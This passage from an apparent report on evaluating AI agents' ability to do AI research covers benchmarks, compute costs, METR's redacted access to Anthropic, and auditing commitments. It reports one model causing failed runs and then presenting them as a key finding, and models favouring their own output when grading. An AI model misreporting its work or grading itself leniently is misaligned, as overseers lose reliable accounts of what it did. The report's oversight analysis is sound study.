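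Epoch AI has since made the method more systematic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

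A model's score is the share of the quality criteria for human work that its output meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that a score of 65% does not mean a task is 65% automated. The model may have met the easier criteria, and someone still has to find and fix the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If the rest of a report is competent, a mistake like this could make it worse than no report, because a reader might believe it.

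The next round, in November, tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models, however, analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

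Models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to grade by hand. An AI grader with the same preference would give high marks to work that people would reject.

An index averages over different abilities, so it can hide differences of this size. Lee gives an example from the previous generation in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The two models still tied on Epoch AI's own work in October, so a model's scores on particular abilities do not reliably predict its usefulness either.

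The size of the gap is uncertain. In a set of 11 tasks, a model could gain 17 points on average by scoring about 60 points higher on three tasks and no higher on the rest. Evaluators could learn whether the gap is real by giving the models several attempts at each task, though this would require more grading.

The finding that no model met the standard also depends on how Epoch AI maintains its list of tasks. In October, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult but also makes it more likely that every model will fall short. To track progress, evaluators should keep counting the tasks models have mastered.

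### What past work leaves out

All these methods use problems that people have already dealt with. InfraDev includes only changes that were merged and not reverted. An engineer starting a change does not know whether it will work, and sometimes should abandon it, but an agent tested only on merged changes never loses anything by persisting. This matters because agents have trouble deciding whether to stop. For example, the agent tested by Kirgis and colleagues gave up on a solvable problem within a day. Evaluators could add some changes that engineers tried and rightly dropped, and give credit for a well-supported recommendation to stop.

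Public work may also have leaked into training data. The usual check is to compare a model's results on changes made before and after its training cut-off. Deng and colleagues tell agents not to look up the original pull requests, but they do not report results by date. With 36 tasks, such a comparison could detect only a very large effect. If half the tasks fell on each side of the cut-off, the difference in success rates would have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points. The team also plans to release the benchmark, which will let others check it but make leakage more likely in future models.

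Small samples also limit comparisons between models. If two models each resolved about 40% of tasks and their results were independent, evaluators would need around 180 tasks, five times as many as InfraDev has, before a ten-point difference exceeded the margin of error. Using the same tasks for both models reduces that number somewhat, but a larger benchmark would still be hard to build and run because experts have to select every pull request by hand and each attempt occupies a server with eight GPUs.

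A test also leaves out the changes other people make while an engineer is working. vLLM merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. At that rate, an engineer who spent a week on a large change would have to make it work with around 450 others. The agent in InfraDev works on a copy that nobody else is changing, and it doesn't have to satisfy reviewers, who often reject code that passes every test.

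Evaluators can restore some of the missing context. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work in which the agent gets many files and applications it doesn't need. An InfraDev task could similarly include the project's discussions up to the day the work began, instead of a specification written afterwards. The agent would have to work out what the change was supposed to achieve and which discussions still applied. Grading would become harder because agents could reasonably arrive at different designs, and tests that depend on fixed names could no longer score them all.

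## Who can run realistic tests

InfraDev reserved a server with eight GPUs for every attempt, and OpenAI builds its internal tests from code that outsiders can't see. Outside evaluators who want to run realistic tests therefore need a lot of computing power and access to a developer's models, code and internal records.

### What the computing power costs

GPU rental prices depend on the chip and the contract. The costs below assume $4 per GPU-hour, a round number chosen for comparison.

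| Test | GPU-hours | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| RSIBench-Infra, five-task version, one model | up to 5 × 1 GPU × 8 hours = 40 | $160 |
| Singularity-Bench, one agent | about 350 | $1,400 |
| InfraDev, one model | up to 36 tasks × 8 GPUs × 2.5 hours = 720 | $2,900 |
| RSIBench-Infra, all 20 tasks, one model | up to 177 accelerators × 8 hours = 1,416 | $5,700 |
| Singularity-Bench, all the main results | about 4,000 | $16,000 |
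| One run on 1,000 GPUs for a day | 24,000 | $96,000 |

The 177 accelerators are the total across the 20 tasks, the largest of which use 32 each. The figures for InfraDev and RSIBench-Infra leave out grading and assume that agents use their full time limits, which they often don't. GPT-6 Sol averaged 44 minutes per InfraDev task, or about 210 GPU-hours in total. Grading can add a lot, as in Singularity-Bench, where the agents' time limits add up to 262 GPU-hours, so scoring probably took at least a quarter of the 350. Model fees are smaller, at $425 for Claude Opus 5.5 on all six tasks.

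A well-funded university group could pay for any of the existing tests, although Zhou and colleagues used computing power that NVIDIA donated. Deng and colleagues warn that high costs limit how many tasks a benchmark can include and who can run it. They let tasks share software and model files, which roughly halved the storage needed for two of their three projects.

A test on 1,000 GPUs costs far more, mainly because evaluators have to repeat it. Results vary a lot even for one agent. In Singularity-Bench, the serving engine that Opus 5.5 built earned $11.07 per GPU-hour at medium reasoning effort and $7.31 at high effort. That gap is larger than the $1.82 by which Opus 5.5 led GPT-6.1 Sol in the main comparison. With one run per model, evaluators can't tell whether the higher score came from a better model or from luck.

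A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

runs per model ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model, and *d* is the difference between the two models' true averages. If *d* equals *s*, each model needs 16 runs:

total cost = 2 models × 16 runs × $96,000 ≈ $3.1 million

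If the difference is only half as large, each model needs 64 runs and the cost rises to about $12.3 million. A leading developer could easily afford this. OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs, and $12.3 million is less than 0.3% of that.

Some skills are cheaper to test. To see whether an agent can diagnose a hang, evaluators could start a job from a saved state, inject a fault and stop after an hour. Each run would cost $4,000, so 32 runs would cost $128,000. They would have to inject the fault anyway, because at the rate of interruptions Meta recorded for Llama 3, a day-long run on 1,000 GPUs has only about a 37% chance of being interrupted. Testing whether an agent can choose the right method for a large run is harder to shorten, because the result may not be clear until the run is well advanced.

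### What outsiders can see

METR has had the most extensive access so far, for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided: measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. According to Brinsa, METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. It could not have told from release dates alone when a model began to help with research.

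Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone chose its methods and conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

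METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Other analysts might therefore have reached a different estimate from the same data, but nobody outside the two organisations can analyse it.

Redactions were a smaller problem in an earlier METR exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and, apart from cases noted in the report, removed nothing important to its conclusions. Redactions were probably less of a problem because the exercise was about misalignment, the risk that AI agents used inside a company might act against its intentions. Evidence of misbehaviour may embarrass a developer, but details of how it improves its models faster would help its competitors, so developers have the strongest reason to hide the evidence most useful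 for understanding frontier research.

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is contesting the redactions and asked Anthropic for the full assessment on 27 November. Anthropic refused a week later in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in private. This answers Anthropic's stated reason,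 since a confidential copy would help competitors only if it leaked.

### Testing a restricted model

Outsiders may also be testing a more restricted model than a developer's staff use. Wu and colleagues could score Opus 5.5 on only 10 of the 20 tasks in RSIBench-Infra, because the API (the interface outside programs use to call the model) returned safety-policy errors on the others.

Wu and colleagues excluded the blocked tasks, which gave Opus 5.5 a success rate of 80% (eight of ten). Counting the blocked tasks as failures would have made it 40%. Neither figure measures how useful the model would be to Anthropic's own engineers if the filters don't apply to them.

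Developers could solve this by giving approved evaluators an account with fewer restrictions. But evaluators with special access, or with a developer's code, become more attractive targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that held the code for a frontier training run would need much stronger protection, which small organisations may find hard to afford.

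### Cheaper tests and public computing power

One way to save money is to use small tests as stand-ins and check them against a few large ones. RSIBench-Infra offers an early trial of this idea. Its five-task version uses a single GPU and costs about a thirty-fifth as much as the full set. The scores below place the official recipe at 0.5 and the estimated hardware limit at 1:

| Model | All 20 tasks | Five-task version |
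|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.667 | 0.641 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.627 | 0.597 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.626 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.614 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.577 | 0.670 |
| Seed Evolving | 0.570 | 0.602 |

The small version ranks the models very differently from the full set. Qwen3.8-Max comes fifth on the full set and first on the small one. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about −0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The small version's five tasks are also part of the full set, which should have made the rankings more alike.

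With six models and one run per task, much of the disagreement could be due to chance. The five tasks also include no training and no work across several GPUs. A better-chosen set might do well, but evaluators would have to run large tests to show this. A single run of six models on 1,000 GPUs would cost $576,000 at the assumed price, and evaluators might have to repeat the check as models change.

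Governments could instead lend evaluators computing power through a public cluster, so that they depend less on donations from companies with an interest in the results. Singularity-Bench, written partly by NVIDIA researchers, compares agents with human-built systems that include NVIDIA's Dynamo. There is no sign that this biased the results, since two agents beat Dynamo, but evaluators who rely on donated computing power can test only what donors are willing to support.

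Even a public cluster of 1,000 GPUs could compare at most 11 pairs of models a year, because the 32 runs in the cheaper comparison would occupy it for 32 days. Even with this computing power, evaluators could use open-source training software but would still lack a developer's private code, unreleased models and records of past failures.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

A developer already has the chips, the code and its best models, so it could run the tests itself and let an outsider audit them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that audits can find faults. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly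 because it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

An auditor of this kind judges tests that the developer chose and ran. If the developer used a poor harness or left out the hardest problems, the auditor may notice but can't supply the missing results. Audits can also come late. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, nearly four months after the mid-July date of the models it covered. METR estimates that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every four months.

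Evaluators who work inside an AI company could find problems sooner. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. Anthropic's conditions for independence include a ban on evaluators holding shares in the company they assess.

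EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team uses company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. In the article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Embedded staff can repeat a test on the developer's own systems, but outsiders can't check the result if the developer redacts the details.

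Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. According to Gyges, the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

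The criticism about social ties is a fair reason to use several evaluators, but METR's published record is some evidence against it. METR rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic report and found that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold earlier than it admitted. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access or remove its evidence, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator's supervisors for findings it dislikes.

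### What developers have agreed to

In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

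Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor could satisfy that wording by checking whether a company follows its own procedures, without testing any agent on AI research. The January standards could require such tests, but a standard for internal controls would not normally specify which abilities a company must test.

The UK government said on 3 December, in its answer to a written question (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), that its AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. The institute will also publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. The answer mentions security risks but not AI research ability.

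Developers can apparently refuse these tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. That month another parliamentary committee asked the government, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering legal requirements.

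The government was answering a question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. But a model can speed up research inside a company long before its release, or without being released at all, so testing before deployment may also come too late for this purpose.

The commitments that do cover AI research are the companies' own, such as the thresholds Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set for themselves. Each company chooses the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further by proposing three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The plan would help outsiders measure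 the company's pace, but it does not commit Anthropic to letting them run their own experiments on its clusters.

New laws could make the question more pressing. White's letter mentions Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. To enforce that limit, a regulator would have to measure how much AI contributes to a developer's progress, and the redacted version of METR's assessment is too imprecise for that.
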